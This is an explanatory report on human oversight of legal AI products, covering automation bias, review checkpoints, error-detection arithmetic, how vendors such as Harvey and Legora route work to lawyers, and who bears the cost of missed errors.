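# Human oversight in legal AI products and automation bias

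## What do legal AI products do, and what counts as human oversight of them?

Legal AI products are programs that do parts of legal work, such as researching the law, drafting documents, reviewing contracts or sorting requests to a legal department. Most now run on generative AI, which produces new text in response to an instruction. Lawyers took them up quickly. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in the year to 2025, and organisation-wide use reached roughly 40% in 2026.

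*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. In legal work the overseer is usually a lawyer, who is also professionally responsible for the result.

### From language model to agent

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which advises judges in England and Wales, defines a large language model as a program that has learned, from an enormous quantity of text, to predict the next word or part of a word in a sentence. If a lawyer asks a model on its own whether a landlord may refuse consent to a sublease, it produces the words most likely to follow, given its training text. The answer may well be right, but the model does not consult a statute or a law report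 to produce it, and if it cites a case that does not exist, the name, court and year look just like those of a real one. Invented or unsupported output that a model presents as fact is usually called hallucination. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model lacks changes in the law made after its training and tends to lose consistency over long tasks with many stages.

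A retrieval-based research tool searches a database of cases and statutes before it writes an answer. The software turns the lawyer's question into a query and gives the passages it finds to a model, which writes an answer that cites them. The lawyer can open each source, and the publisher can update the database without retraining the model. The search may still miss the leading case, and the model may still misdescribe a real case.

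An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, without a prompt for each step. Harvey's *How AI Agents are Changing the Way Lawyers do Legal Work* (2026) divides the work into five stages: plan, research, work, deliver and review. For example, if a lawyer asks for a mark-up of the other side's services agreement, the agent may ask whether to concentrate on liability and indemnities or cover all the material terms. It shows her a plan, gathers the firm's own documents and outside legal sources, writes the changes and comments, and returns a marked-up contract. Harvey sells the product, so its account shows an agent working as intended. With a chat assistant, the lawyer asks each question herself and combines the answers, so she at least looks at every one. An agent makes the choices in between, such as which precedent to follow and which clauses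 to leave alone, without her unless the product pauses for her input.

Some definitions go further and include having little or no supervision as part of being an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as acting "with little to no human oversight". A definition for legal products should not fix the amount of oversight in advance, because the vendor and the law firm choose it.

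Liu and colleagues sort the legal uses of agents into five groups: search and research, litigation, compliance, advice and transactions, and administration. For someone who has to check the work, it is more useful to sort products by what lands on the desk:

- Research products return an answer with authorities.
- Drafting products return a document, say a motion or a list of questions for a witness.
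- Contract review products compare a contract with a checklist or with the client's preferred terms and list the departures, or pull the same few facts (renewal date, governing law) out of thousands of contracts.
- Intake products receive requests. When a sales team wants a confidentiality agreement, the product classifies the request and either answers it from a template or passes it to a lawyer.

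One vendor may sell all four, and one agent may combine them.

### What makes a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where the product stops, or should stop, for a person to inspect, approve or change the work. Checkpoints vary widely in what the reviewer sees, who the reviewer is, whether the work waits for approval, and what the reviewer can still change or undo.

How much a reviewer can check in the time she has depends largely on what she is shown. Harvey claims that a lawyer can review a mark-up in minutes if each comment cites the clause that triggered it, and must otherwise reread the contract from scratch. Exception-based review is more limiting, because a person sees only the cases that the system or a rule singles out. A lawyer using an intake product of this kind may study every request it marks as unusual but never see an unusual request that it misclassified as routine.

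The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, offers a usable test for reviewers in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment. The test is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has "the authority, discretion and competence to alter it". It was written for hiring, but it applies reasonably well to legal practice. A junior lawyer who may correct typing errors but not reopen the argument lacks the authority. A lack of competence can be harder to notice. Harvey concedes that an associate who has never drafted a witness outline from scratch cannot tell when the agent's version leaves out the question that matters.

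Forms of oversight differ in whether the work waits for a lawyer. A product might hold a letter until a lawyer approves it, or send the letter and copy the lawyer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around agents, distinguishes stops that a designer sets in advance for particular actions from reviews that the system requests during a run, for instance when its behaviour looks unusual or its costs mount. A law firm might require approval before the agent sends anything outside the firm, and let the agent request a review when two sources conflict. Requests alone are a weak safeguard because the system must first detect a problem, and a confident hallucination gives it no sign of one.

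The EU's AI Act offers a legal model for the last question, about changing and undoing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do, including disregard, override or reverse its output and bring it to a safe halt. The article binds only high-risk systems, but its list makes sense for any product that takes actions. A lawyer can throw away a draft, but she can't make an opponent forget a privileged document that an agent has already sent. Even when nothing has been sent, some of the agent's choices may be hard to change. If a long run ends the evening before a deal closes, she can still reword the due diligence report, but she probably can't change which 30 of the 300 contracts the agent chose to read in full.

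These questions also distinguish real review from a signature at the end. In one of the ICO's case studies, a recruiting manager was trained to look at every candidate's score, but he reads the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who scrolls through a finished brief and signs it has authorised the brief without reviewing it. Her signature establishes who is responsible, but it is poor evidence of how well the brief was checked. Williams argues that court rules requiring lawyers to certify their review have the same limitation, because certification indicates that a review took place, while the review's effectiveness depends on failure rates that nobody has measured. He cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case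 in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though her firm had a written policy of independent verification.

More stops do not necessarily mean more oversight. Every stop adds friction, the time and effort that a product demands of its user, including the effort of checking. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that approval requests degrade the quality of review when they come too often or under time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving but stop paying close attention to what they approve. A product that stops ten times may get less scrutiny than one that stops twice at the right places.

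### Errors that a reviewer can look up, and errors that she cannot

A commission error is something wrong in the output. The usual legal example is an invented case, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a court sanctioned lawyers who had cited fictitious decisions. Misquoted judgments and misstated holdings are also commission errors. An omission error is the absence of something the output should include, such as a controlling authority, which is a decision the court must follow.

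Invented citations and missing authorities require different work from the reviewer. She can check for an invented citation by searching Westlaw, a commercial database of case law, and will know within a minute or so if no such case comes up. A misstated holding takes longer to check because she has to read the case, but she knows which case to read. When an authority is missing, nothing in the memo points to it. A memo that overlooks the leading decision can be fluent and accurate in every sentence, with citations that all check out. To discover the gap, she has to redo the legal research she used the product to avoid.

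Williams's conclusion that review of the output cannot catch omissions "even in principle" seems slightly too strong, because a specialist who already knows the leading case will notice its absence. Williams himself reports a New York judge's complaint that AI-generated filings ignore controlling appellate authority, which the judge could notice only because he knew what was missing. The judiciary's guidance in England and Wales likewise says that AI tools can help a judge find material she would recognise as correct, but are a poor way to find new information she cannot verify.

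The claim also depends on the source being open-ended. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), a paper on evaluating legal answers, includes interviews with four lawyers about how they check a colleague's output. One compares each sentence with the relevant part of the contract. Another makes a list first, so that if there are five exceptions, all five have to appear. A third searches the contract by keyword for anything the answer missed. Four people are a very small sample, but their methods show why omissions are manageable in contract review, where the whole source is one document on the reviewer's screen. Technology-assisted review, an older technique in which software learns from lawyers' selections to pick out relevant documents for disclosure, has a similar advantage. Its set of documents is fixed, unlike the sources in open legal research, so lawyers can sample it and estimate how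 many relevant documents the software missed.

### Relying too much, too little, and appropriately

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking and judging for oneself. For example, a lawyer remembers a limitation period (the deadline for bringing a claim) as six years, the product gives three, and she changes her advice to three without opening the statute. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failures warrant. For example, an associate who has compared forty contract summaries with the contracts and found them all accurate stops opening the contracts, although the product still gets some wrong. In practice the two overlap, and people use the terms differently. The AI Act describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on output, which would cover both lawyers. The *International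 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as placing more trust in a system than is warranted. That definition concerns the lawyer's attitude, but the advice a client receives depends on what the lawyer does.

To avoid both failings, researchers aim for appropriate reliance, which means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A lawyer relies appropriately when she keeps the product's correct summary of a break clause and strikes out its wrong notice period. Redoing the correct summary out of general suspicion would be under-reliance, and would cost the client money. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses that a person who follows an accurate system on everything is merely complying with it, even if her results are good, because she is not telling right advice from wrong.

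The outcome-based definition of appropriate reliance is open to a serious objection. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that two pieces of advice may look exactly alike to the user, yet under this definition it is appropriate to accept the correct one and inappropriate to accept the wrong one. The paper proposes judging the user's strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate whenever she should expect the AI to do better than she would. By that standard, a lawyer who lets a well-tested product extract governing-law clauses from 5,000 contracts acts properly even if some come out wrong. This is probably the better standard for working lawyers. The outcome-based definition remains in use because experimenters can score it, and because a client with a wrong contract term cares about the outcome.

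### The error rate and the detection rate

Two quantities bring these ideas together. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's outputs that contain a material error. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that the human reviewer catches. If each faulty output contains one error, the residual error, which remains after human review, is

residual error = e × (1 − d).

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports experimental values for both. The AI's advice was wrong on 25% of trials, so e was 0.25. Participants overrode that wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials, which makes d about 0.39 and leaves wrong advice standing in 15.3% of trials. They also rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials. A high d is not enough, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the correct advice. In one condition, participants caught 43.8% of the wrong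 advice and accepted 67.8% of the correct advice. In another, they caught only 35.4% and accepted 77.4%, but made more correct decisions overall because most of the advice was right.

A legal AI product can improve without making the client any safer if the reviewer becomes less careful. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 research memos contain an error and the reviewer catches 16, so 4 get through. A better version of the product makes only 5 errors, but if the reviewer has relaxed and catches only 1, 4 still get through. She can't tell this from her own experience, because she would find one mistake in 100 memos whether the product had made one and she caught it, or had made five and she missed four.

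The detection rate, d, can also fall even if the reviewer works just as hard. Suppose the original 20 errors were 10 invented citations, of which she catches 9, and 10 missing authorities, of which she catches 1, so 10 errors get through. If the vendor then eliminates invented citations, e halves and d drops from 50% to 10%, but 9 errors still get through.

Lawyers may review less carefully as products improve and there is rarely anything to correct. Whether they do is an empirical question, but there is an old reason to suspect it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to step in when it fails. Legal AI adds commercial pressure to remove review steps, because vendors compete to offer agents that finish more of the task unaided, and customers may notice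 the friction each step adds.

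## At which points do current products ask a lawyer to review?

Some legal AI products on sale in 2026 hold every answer until a lawyer approves it, while others answer routine requests without involving a lawyer. This difference is clearest in software for in-house legal departments, which receive many similar requests from colleagues. Most public descriptions of this software come from vendors, or from trade news sites that relay their announcements, so they explain how a product should work but seldom how often it fails.

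An invented request makes the designs easier to compare. A sales employee at a software company forwards a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the parties promise to keep each other's information secret, and asks the legal department whether she can sign it. A prospective customer drafted it. Most of the text is standard, but the clause on the use of information ends with a sentence that bars the software company from selling to the customer's competitors for two years. Any lawyer who read that sentence would want it removed. The department has a playbook, a document listing the terms the company prefers and those it will accept. For NDAs, the playbook covers the length of the secrecy obligation, the governing law and the return of documents. It has no entry on sales restrictions, because nobody expected to find one in an NDA.

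### Approval of each step

The most cautious products automate only the tasks that come before the legal work. LegalOn's *Fixing In-House Legal's Biggest Hidden Bottleneck* (2026) describes an agent that gathers missing information and clarifies a request before it reaches the legal team. Here the agent might ask the sales employee who the customer is and what she plans to disclose. A lawyer would then read the NDA herself and very probably see the restriction.

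CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Thomson Reuters, the publisher of Westlaw, also does some of the reading, but a lawyer sets up each job. In the due diligence example in the company's *Ethical requirements*, she first picks a skill, such as a word-by-word review of every document or a broader analysis of trends across a larger set. She names the relevant concepts, such as "change of control", and decides which documents the software may read. CoCounsel then returns its findings, each with a footnote that links to the exact place in the source. Thomson Reuters reports that one attorney is comfortable giving an assistant instructions and checking the result, but thinks software goes too far when it takes unreviewed steps on its own.

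Suppose the lawyer asks CoCounsel for the NDA's secrecy period and governing law. The footnotes point her to those two clauses but not to the sales restriction. She would find it if she had asked about a broader concept, such as limits on the company's business, or if she read the whole contract, which is short. Harvey's contract review has a similar gap. According to Harvey's *Legal at the Speed of Business*, the tool compares a contract with a playbook and suggests wording that the lawyer can insert as tracked changes. She decides on every change, but if the playbook has no entry on sales restrictions, the tool has no basis for suggesting one. The advantage with Harvey is that she has the contract open while she works.

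A Thomson Reuters team regularly audits CoCounsel's output against known correct answers, but the company's article gives no results. Thomson Reuters also says that vendors of agents are "embedding human-validated checkpoints throughout autonomous work", but doesn't explain where those checkpoints are or whether a customer can remove them.

### Approval of a plan

Harvey's agents show the lawyer a plan before they start. Harvey writes that the lawyer "can" review it, which leaves open whether the agent waits for the review. Harvey's *Four Questions to Evaluate Your Firm's Agent Governance* (2026), which advises law firms, lists review of the proposed approach as something effective supervision "may include". Firms therefore seem able to choose whether to require this review, and they can also build custom agents around their own templates and review steps.

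For the NDA, the plan might be to compare the contract with the playbook, mark any departures and draft a reply. The plan does not mention the restriction, so the lawyer cannot object to it at this stage. She can notice, though, that the agent will look in the contract only for points in the playbook and will not examine other terms. If she adds an instruction to list every obligation that the playbook does not cover, the agent has a fair chance of finding the restriction, and of finding other unexpected terms in later contracts if the department keeps the instruction.

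Approving a plan can therefore prevent a whole class of omissions with very little effort. But doing it well is quite hard, because the lawyer has to imagine what might go wrong before anything has. A plan of sensible steps gives her little to react to.

### Review of the finished draft

Legora, a Swedish vendor and Harvey's main rival, launched Intake in October 2026. LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026) reports that an employee sends a request by mentioning Legora in Slack, the workplace chat program. Legora's agent asks for any missing information, creates a task that the legal department can track and writes a first draft using the department's playbooks. A lawyer reviews the draft before anything goes back to the employee.

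Legora has since extended the product to other channels. Sugue (2026) reports in *Legora adds Teams intake & AI search to Microsoft 365* that staff could send requests through Microsoft Teams by 20 November. They can also use a shared Outlook mailbox, according to *Legora går djupare in hos Microsoft*, a Swedish news report from Realtid. Realtid also reports Legora's assurance that the agent asks for approval before it sends or books anything.

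Wordsmith, which sells only to in-house legal departments, supports the same kind of review. According to Slack's website, the legal team can approve a drafted answer, edit it or pass it to someone else before Wordsmith shares it more widely.

With either product, the lawyer would receive the NDA with, say, two marked changes, one to the secrecy period and one to the governing law, and a draft reply telling the sales employee that she can sign once the customer accepts them. The restriction would remain in the contract as unmarked text. The lawyer is the last person likely to catch it, and she still can, since she has the contract and the reply has not gone out. But she has to read the parts that the agent left unchanged. If she reads only the two changes and the reply, she will find nothing wrong.

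LawFuel's report describes how a request normally moves through Legora's Intake. It does not cover whether a department can switch off the review for simple requests, or whether the product records how long the lawyer had the draft open before approving it. A firm would need something like that record to know whether its reviewers were reading the drafts.

### The supervision queue

Flank, another vendor, also puts a person between the agent and the employee, but groups the reviews together. In the sponsored article *The Front Door Your Legal Team Already Has*, its co-founder Jones describes an agent that reads the emails in a legal department's inbox and classifies them by the department's own rules. Complex requests go to a lawyer with a summary and a first analysis. For low-risk requests that a playbook covers fully, agents do all the work and place the result in a supervision queue for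 review before the employee gets an answer.

Formally, this provides as much review as Legora's Intake, because a person approves every answer, but the reviewer is working through a list of items that the software has already labelled as straightforward. Jones denies that this merely moves the bottleneck from sorting to reviewing, because a request that arrives with a summary takes far less time than a raw email. He is probably right about the time, but the agent also writes the summary, so a lawyer who relies on it shares the agent's misunderstandings. In his example, a lawyer who used to sort sixty emails each morning now has forty-five minutes for "the things that actually need her". Divided equally among sixty requests, that is 45 seconds each, and he clearly expects the straightforward ones to get less than that.

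How the NDA reaches a lawyer depends on how the agent classifies it. Jones's example is that an NDA from a Fortune 500 company should take a different route from a start-up's. If the customer is a large company and the rules send such contracts to a lawyer, she is assigned the NDA and will probably read it through. If the agent classes the contract as routine, the same lawyer may see it in the queue as one of twenty standard NDAs with two small changes. She could still open it, but has less reason to.

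The department writes the routing rules, and Jones advises buyers to ask any vendor whether they can override a routing decision. He gives no figures for how often Flank's classification is wrong. He warns that a classifier with less grasp of context than the person it replaces "fails on day one". A department would soon notice a failure that bad, but it could use a classifier that misjudges one NDA in two hundred for years without noticing.

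### Exception-based review, and the two products called Intake

Harvey announced a product called Intake within about a day of Legora announcing one with the same name. Both companies call theirs a "front door" for legal requests, according to Legal Cheek's *Awkward! Legal AI rivals Legora and Harvey unveil same-named products* (2026). For oversight, the products differ in what happens after the agent has done its work. LawFuel reports that Harvey's Intake captures a request in whatever tool the employee already uses, gathers context, runs an approved agent and brings in a lawyer when review is needed. Legal Cheek adds that Intake returns answers according to rules that the legal team sets. On its product page, Harvey promises to route each request to the right product area, agent or legal professional.

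At Legora a lawyer checks every draft, while at Harvey a rule or an agent has to decide that a lawyer should. Harvey does not explain on its page who or what makes that decision, which settings a new customer starts with, or what share of requests reaches a lawyer. The difference may be smaller in practice than in the announcements, because a cautious Harvey customer could presumably write a rule that sends everything to a lawyer, and a busy Legora customer can approve drafts unread. In mid-October, Legora's product was live and Harvey was about to open early access. Harvey's claim that it "resolves every request end-to-end" does little to distinguish the products, because Legora also advertises its wider agent system as a way to carry out complex legal work end to end, and still keeps the lawyer's review in Intake.

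Harvey's Intake is also hard to reconcile with the company's own advice. In June Harvey told law firms and legal departments that a lawyer must review all agent output before anyone relies on it or shares it, and called this "non-negotiable". An answer that an agent sends directly to a sales employee meets that requirement only if approving the agent and its rules beforehand counts as reviewing its later output, and a professional regulator might not accept that it does.

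Other vendors describe when a lawyer steps in using equally general terms. In Wordsmith's intake product, the department writes plain-language rules for which messages become tasks, who owns them and when an agent may start on its own. Wordsmith brings in a lawyer if something "requires judgement". Coheso (2026), which sells a similar product, lets its AI determine whether an employee's question calls for self-service or formal legal work, and its agents can reply to employees directly "when appropriate". Plain-language rules are easy for lawyers to write, but the software has to interpret them for each request. A rule that sends unusual terms to a lawyer works only when the software recognises a term as unusual.

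In the example, the agent compares the NDA with the playbook, corrects two familiar departures and has no reason to ask a lawyer to review the contract. The sales employee gets a quick answer. She may now be the only person on her side who could notice the restriction before the company signs. She might even understand its commercial effect better than a lawyer would, since she knows which of the customer's competitors she hopes to sell to. But she sent the contract to the legal department so that she would not have to study it, and she can reasonably assume from the reply that someone has. If the agent does recognise the sentence as odd, the design works very well, because a lawyer receives one contract with one sentence to look at and has time to deal with it.

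The formula for residual error shows how much depends on that recognition. Let q be the share of faulty outputs that the system sends to a reviewer, and r the share of those that she catches. The detection rate d is then q × r, so

residual error = e × (1 − q × r).

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 contract reviews contain an error, and the system sends 30 of those 50 to a lawyer, so q is 0.6. If she catches nine out of ten, she finds 27 errors and 23 get through. Even if she were perfect, 20 would get through because she never sees them. If all 1,000 reviews go to her, q is 1 and the result depends only on r, the share of errors she catches. She would find 45 errors if she still caught nine out of ten, but only 20 if the volume reduced her catch rate to four out of ten. Exception-based review therefore makes sense when the system is good at identifying its own weak cases and the reviewer is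 much more careful with a short list. Vendors could measure q by planting known errors and counting how many reach a lawyer, but neither Harvey nor Wordsmith gives such a figure with its product description.

Contract requests in Harvey's Intake flow into Contract Intelligence, another Harvey product. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Announces Contract Intelligence for Inhouse* (2026) lists features that draw on negotiation patterns from earlier agreements and automatically update playbooks as the company signs new contracts. If the sales employee signs the NDA, its two-year sales ban becomes part of that history. Unless a lawyer checks the updates, a later agent might treat the ban as a term the company has accepted before, which may make it harder to catch the next time.

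### Automatic handling within set limits

Wordsmith says a department can choose whether work that meets its rules starts automatically or waits for approval. A lawyer can still review the finished work after an automatic start, but Slack describes how a team can reduce review over time. The team begins with human review, watches how Wordsmith applies its policies, and then decides which questions are ready for more automation.

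How far customers have gone in that direction is unclear, and Wordsmith's own descriptions differ on how much people are involved. Its description of automated drafting includes the steps "route for approval, and send" but also promises that no manual step is required. A page comparing the product with Legora describes Wordsmith as preparing the next step "with lawyers making the decisions". Slack reports that some customers cut contract review time by up to 85%, but there is no matching figure for errors.

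Checkbox, another intake vendor, puts the lawyer's review after the answer. Its AI answers a question at once if it can, and lawyers can later edit a wrong or outdated answer in a dashboard (Checkbox, 2026). The corrected version appears the next time someone asks something similar. This is a sensible way to improve answers to recurring questions, such as those about travel policy. But the first person to ask keeps the wrong answer unless somebody follows up, and a signed contract is much harder to correct than a policy answer.

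If the department lets the software handle all NDAs from start to finish, no lawyer sees the restriction before the company signs. Only the lawyer who set the software's limits, perhaps months earlier, could have stopped it. If she had allowed automatic handling only for unaltered NDAs on the company's own template, the customer's draft would have gone to a lawyer. This limit is much more reliable than a rule about unusual terms, because software can compare a document with a template word by word without understanding an added clause. It also automates fewer requests, since many customers insist on their own forms.

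### Setting the limits in advance

Harvey's governance guidance explains the reasoning behind the last two designs. It cites RSGI research in which 68% of law firms and in-house teams were deploying agents, and more than one in five law firms were running at least 50 in production. Harvey says its own customers run more than 700,000 agent tasks a day. Lawyers cannot approve each step at such volumes, so Harvey advises firms to set an agent's limits before it starts instead of supervising every prompt. The guidance's four questions are what the agent can reach, which actions it may take alone, how lawyers review its work, and who may build and publish agents for others.

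On the second question, Harvey suggests that many firms will let agents research, summarise, extract terms and prepare first drafts without interruption. Its examples of actions that might need a lawyer's approval are sending communications outside the firm, updating official records, finalising documents and doing anything with legal, ethical or business consequences. The wording of such a list matters. In the example, the reply to the sales employee never leaves the company, so a rule about outside communications would not stop it. A rule about legal consequences should, but only if a person or the system recognises that telling her she can sign has legal consequences.

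Harvey's fourth question is easy to overlook. In its June article, Harvey compared publishing an agent to writing a policy, because everyone who runs the agent follows the process built into it, and warned that a badly configured agent can produce unreliable output at scale. The gap in the NDA playbook is an example of bad configuration. An agent that relies on the incomplete playbook may miss sales restrictions in every NDA the company receives, while a junior lawyer who forgets to look for them makes the error only in the contracts she handles.

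Software can enforce some of these limits at every step, with no person involved. Law firms use Intapp's Walls to maintain ethical walls, which keep lawyers away from the files of clients whose interests conflict with those of their own clients. According to Intapp's *Supercharged AI for the practice of law*, Walls checks each document that Legora retrieves, and each action that its agent takes, against the firm's access policies before allowing it. Firms may not be able to use all of this yet. When Intapp announced the partnership with Legora in August 2026, it said it would deliver the integration in phases and give details of availability later. Intapp (2026) had announced plans for similar enforcement in Harvey that February.

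This kind of screening is valuable and isn't affected by fatigue, but it checks only whether the agent may see a document or take an action, not the quality of the legal work. If the software company sent its NDA to an outside law firm that used Legora, Walls could prevent the agent from opening another client's confidential negotiations with the same customer. It would still allow a review that left the restriction in the NDA unchanged, because the agent is permitted to read that contract.

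A lawyer who moves from checking outputs to setting limits no longer sees the ordinary cases. Suppose her department receives 200 NDAs a month, and the system sends her 20 and answers the other 180 itself, 4 of them wrongly. She can't judge the 180 from the 20 she sees. If she also checked a random 20 of the 180 each month, her sample would have only about a 38% chance of including any of the 4. In most months she would find no errors and couldn't tell whether the system had made any.

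Harvey recommends comprehensive logs of an agent's plans, actions, sources and outputs, which would let her reconstruct the agent's work on any of the 180. Logs are most useful for finding errors in what the agent did. The log for the NDA would show a comparison with the playbook, two departures and two corrections, all accurate. It would have no entry for the sales restriction, because the agent did nothing about it. She would have to read the contract itself to find the omission, and nothing in the log would lead her to pick that contract over the others.

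She also stops learning how the product fails. When she approved every draft, she saw which clauses it handled badly and could use that knowledge to decide which requests were safe to automate. That knowledge goes out of date when the vendor changes the underlying model or customers start using a new form of NDA, but her limits stay the same, and she no longer sees most of the contracts that would show the problem.

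## Who gains from removing a review step, and who pays for a missed error?

A lawyer spends a few minutes reading a routine NDA, and a clause she misses may cost her company a great deal. The person who spends the time is often not the one who bears the loss, so a vendor, a law firm and a client can each reason correctly about the same review step and still disagree about whether to keep it.

### When a review pays for itself

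Let c be the cost of reviewing one output and L the loss from an error that gets through. A review prevents an average loss of e × d × L, so it pays for itself if

e × d × L > c.

In an example with invented figures, ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour costs $50. If she catches 70% of errors and each missed error costs $5,000, her review pays for itself only when more than about 1.4% of outputs contain an error. At a 3% error rate, the $50 review prevents an average loss of $105. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 1%, the review prevents an average loss of only $35, and dropping it makes financial sense.

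The threshold depends heavily on L. The two-year sales ban hidden in the NDA might cost the software company $200,000. If every error cost that much, a ten-minute review would pay for itself even if only one contract in 2,800 contained an error. A small average loss can include a few losses this large, so a department that sets L by its typical mistake will review too little.

The rule compares a review with no review, so it can make a poor review look acceptable. Flank's example implies 45 seconds per request, and a glance that long costs $3.75. If the glance catches 5% of errors, it breaks even at an error rate of 1.5%, almost the same rate as the careful review. But at an error rate of 3%, after costs, the careful review gains $55 per output and the glance gains $3.75.

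The calculation so far assumes that one party pays for the review and bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that a law firm pays for the review but would bear only $1,000 of the $5,000 loss, because the client would absorb the rest. The review is then worth its cost to the firm only if more than about 7% of outputs are faulty. Anyone who would bear less than about $71 of the loss has no financial reason to pay for the review, even if every output were faulty.

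A vendor that bears none of L, the loss from a missed error, gains from removing the review step at any error rate, since review saves it nothing and makes its product slower. A vendor with a poor product loses customers over the errors they notice, but they notice most of them through review, so removing the step also removes much of the evidence that could lead them not to renew.

### What vendors agree to pay for

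Less friction helps a vendor because the product looks faster in a demonstration and people use it more. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* (2026) notes that a tool nobody uses can never show a return, which matters when the customer decides whether to renew.

Published terms leave vendors with little of the loss from a missed error. Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) describes the product as "a research tool" whose output may contain errors or be incomplete, and Harvey does not warrant that the service will be error-free. Neither side pays for the other's indirect losses, including lost profits and revenue. For most other claims, each side's liability is capped at the fees for the previous twelve months or $250,000, whichever is greater. A firm that paid Harvey $400,000 over the year could recover at most $400,000 for all such claims combined.

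If the software company had used Harvey and lost $200,000 in sales because of the ban, it would probably recover nothing. The loss would fall below the cap, but lost revenue is an excluded category. Harvey promises that the service will broadly match its specifications, and it will defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but it gives no similar indemnity for bad legal work. The cap does not apply where the law forbids one, as it may for gross negligence.

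Luminance, which sells contract software, tells customers in its *AI and Legal Disclaimer* that outputs "must be reviewed", are supplied "as is" and are used at the customer's "own and sole risk". Terms for another online service, published on the UK government's procurement site, Contracts Finder, make individual users responsible for verifying the AI's output.

Harvey puts the same responsibility on the lawyer, but in its advice to customers; its clauses on usage, warranty and liability contain no such duty. The Financial Times article *AI agents still need a human in the mix for legal tasks* (Huber, 2025) quotes Harvey's position that "any final output produced should be reviewed thoughtfully by a lawyer". Huber writes that the party liable for mistakes may be "the customer". The advice is sound, and it also protects Harvey, because a customer who skipped the review has a weaker complaint.

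Business software contracts commonly protect the vendor from liability for a customer's mistakes, and no law firm expects the maker of its word processor to pay for a bad brief. But an AI agent's vendor chooses the default settings, which influence how much of the work a lawyer sees. The vendor can tell customers to review everything while selling a product designed for them to review very little, and its contract protects it whether or not they do.

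Such terms may not always protect vendors. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who works on AI, describing OpenAI's changes to its terms as "just a shift in liability" and doubting whether they will be enough. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that AI falsehoods are a foreseeable engineering risk, which changes the analysis of who is responsible. That could help a customer who sues a vendor, but it could also hurt the customer, because a lawyer who has read the vendor's warning could foresee the error too.

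### Law firms and the lawyers who sign

Whether review costs a law firm money depends largely on how the firm charges. Under an hourly fee, it bills the client for the ten minutes, so the step earns $50 as long as the client accepts the bill. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps whatever time it saves. Suppose it handles 1,000 NDAs a year for fixed fees, with the 3% error rate and the $1,000 share of each loss from earlier. Dropping the review saves $50,000 and lets through 21 more errors. These cost the firm $21,000, so it is $29,000 better off. They cost its clients $84,000, and the clients may never learn why their contracts got worse.

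A firm that bills by the hour loses income when a tool saves time, and Artificial Lawyer notes that this makes it hard for law firms to show any financial benefit from efficiency. Such a firm has little reason to rush its reviews, but also little reason to automate work that a machine could do well.

The individual lawyer's incentives can differ from her firm's. If a partner decides that the client will not pay for checking, an associate may do it unpaid in the evening and so bear the cost of checking (c) herself. A target for AI use would also push her to check in her own time if it counted the tasks she ran but not the time she spent checking them. She also bears a part of the loss from a missed error (L) that her firm does not, because her name is on the filing and her career is at risk. Her fear of sanctions may therefore sustain a review that neither the client nor the firm wants to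 pay for, although she will probably do it badly late at night.

The break-even rule leaves out the minimum level of checking that lawyers' professional duties require. According to Williams, a lawyer who finds checking too expensive may decline the task, do without the tool, use it only on parts she can verify, redo the work in full, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk, which may still expose her to liability. She may not rely on the tool without any verification or review, even if the break-even rule favours doing so.

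Insurance also changes who pays. Malpractice policies generally cover negligent work after the firm pays a deductible, and many exclude fines and sanctions. With a $25,000 deductible, the firm would pay for a $5,000 error itself but pass most of the cost of a $2 million error to its insurer. It then has the least financial reason to check the work in which a mistake would do the most harm, unless its insurer asks how it reviews AI output and sets the premium accordingly. The insurance that Harvey promises to carry is of limited help because it can only help pay what Harvey itself owes.

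### In-house departments and clients

An in-house legal department should make better decisions about review, because one company pays both the cost of review (c) and the loss from a missed error (L). But different people within the company bear those costs. The sales employee wants an answer today, the legal department pays for the lawyer's time from its own budget, and the lost sales appear a year later in someone else's figures.

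Time is the department's main constraint. Ryan O'Leary of the research company IDC told Huber that in-house teams are overwhelmed, and that doing more work faster would depend partly on "kind of leaving AI to its own devices". For an overloaded team, $50 understates c. If ten minutes on a routine NDA means ten fewer minutes on an acquisition, c is the loss from whatever goes wrong in the acquisition as a result. That is a good reason to review some things lightly, but a busy department can use it to justify reviewing everything lightly.

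Departments also use AI to avoid paying law firms. Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms* reports a 2025 survey of 657 in-house professionals in which nearly two thirds of teams expected to rely less on outside legal providers because of generative AI. GC AI, a vendor, claims that its users save an average of 14 hours a week and that spending on outside counsel falls by 14%. A company that stops sending contracts to a law firm saves the fee but loses a second reader whom it could sue and who probably has insurance. When its own lawyer and a vendor with a liability cap take over the work, the company bears nearly all of L.

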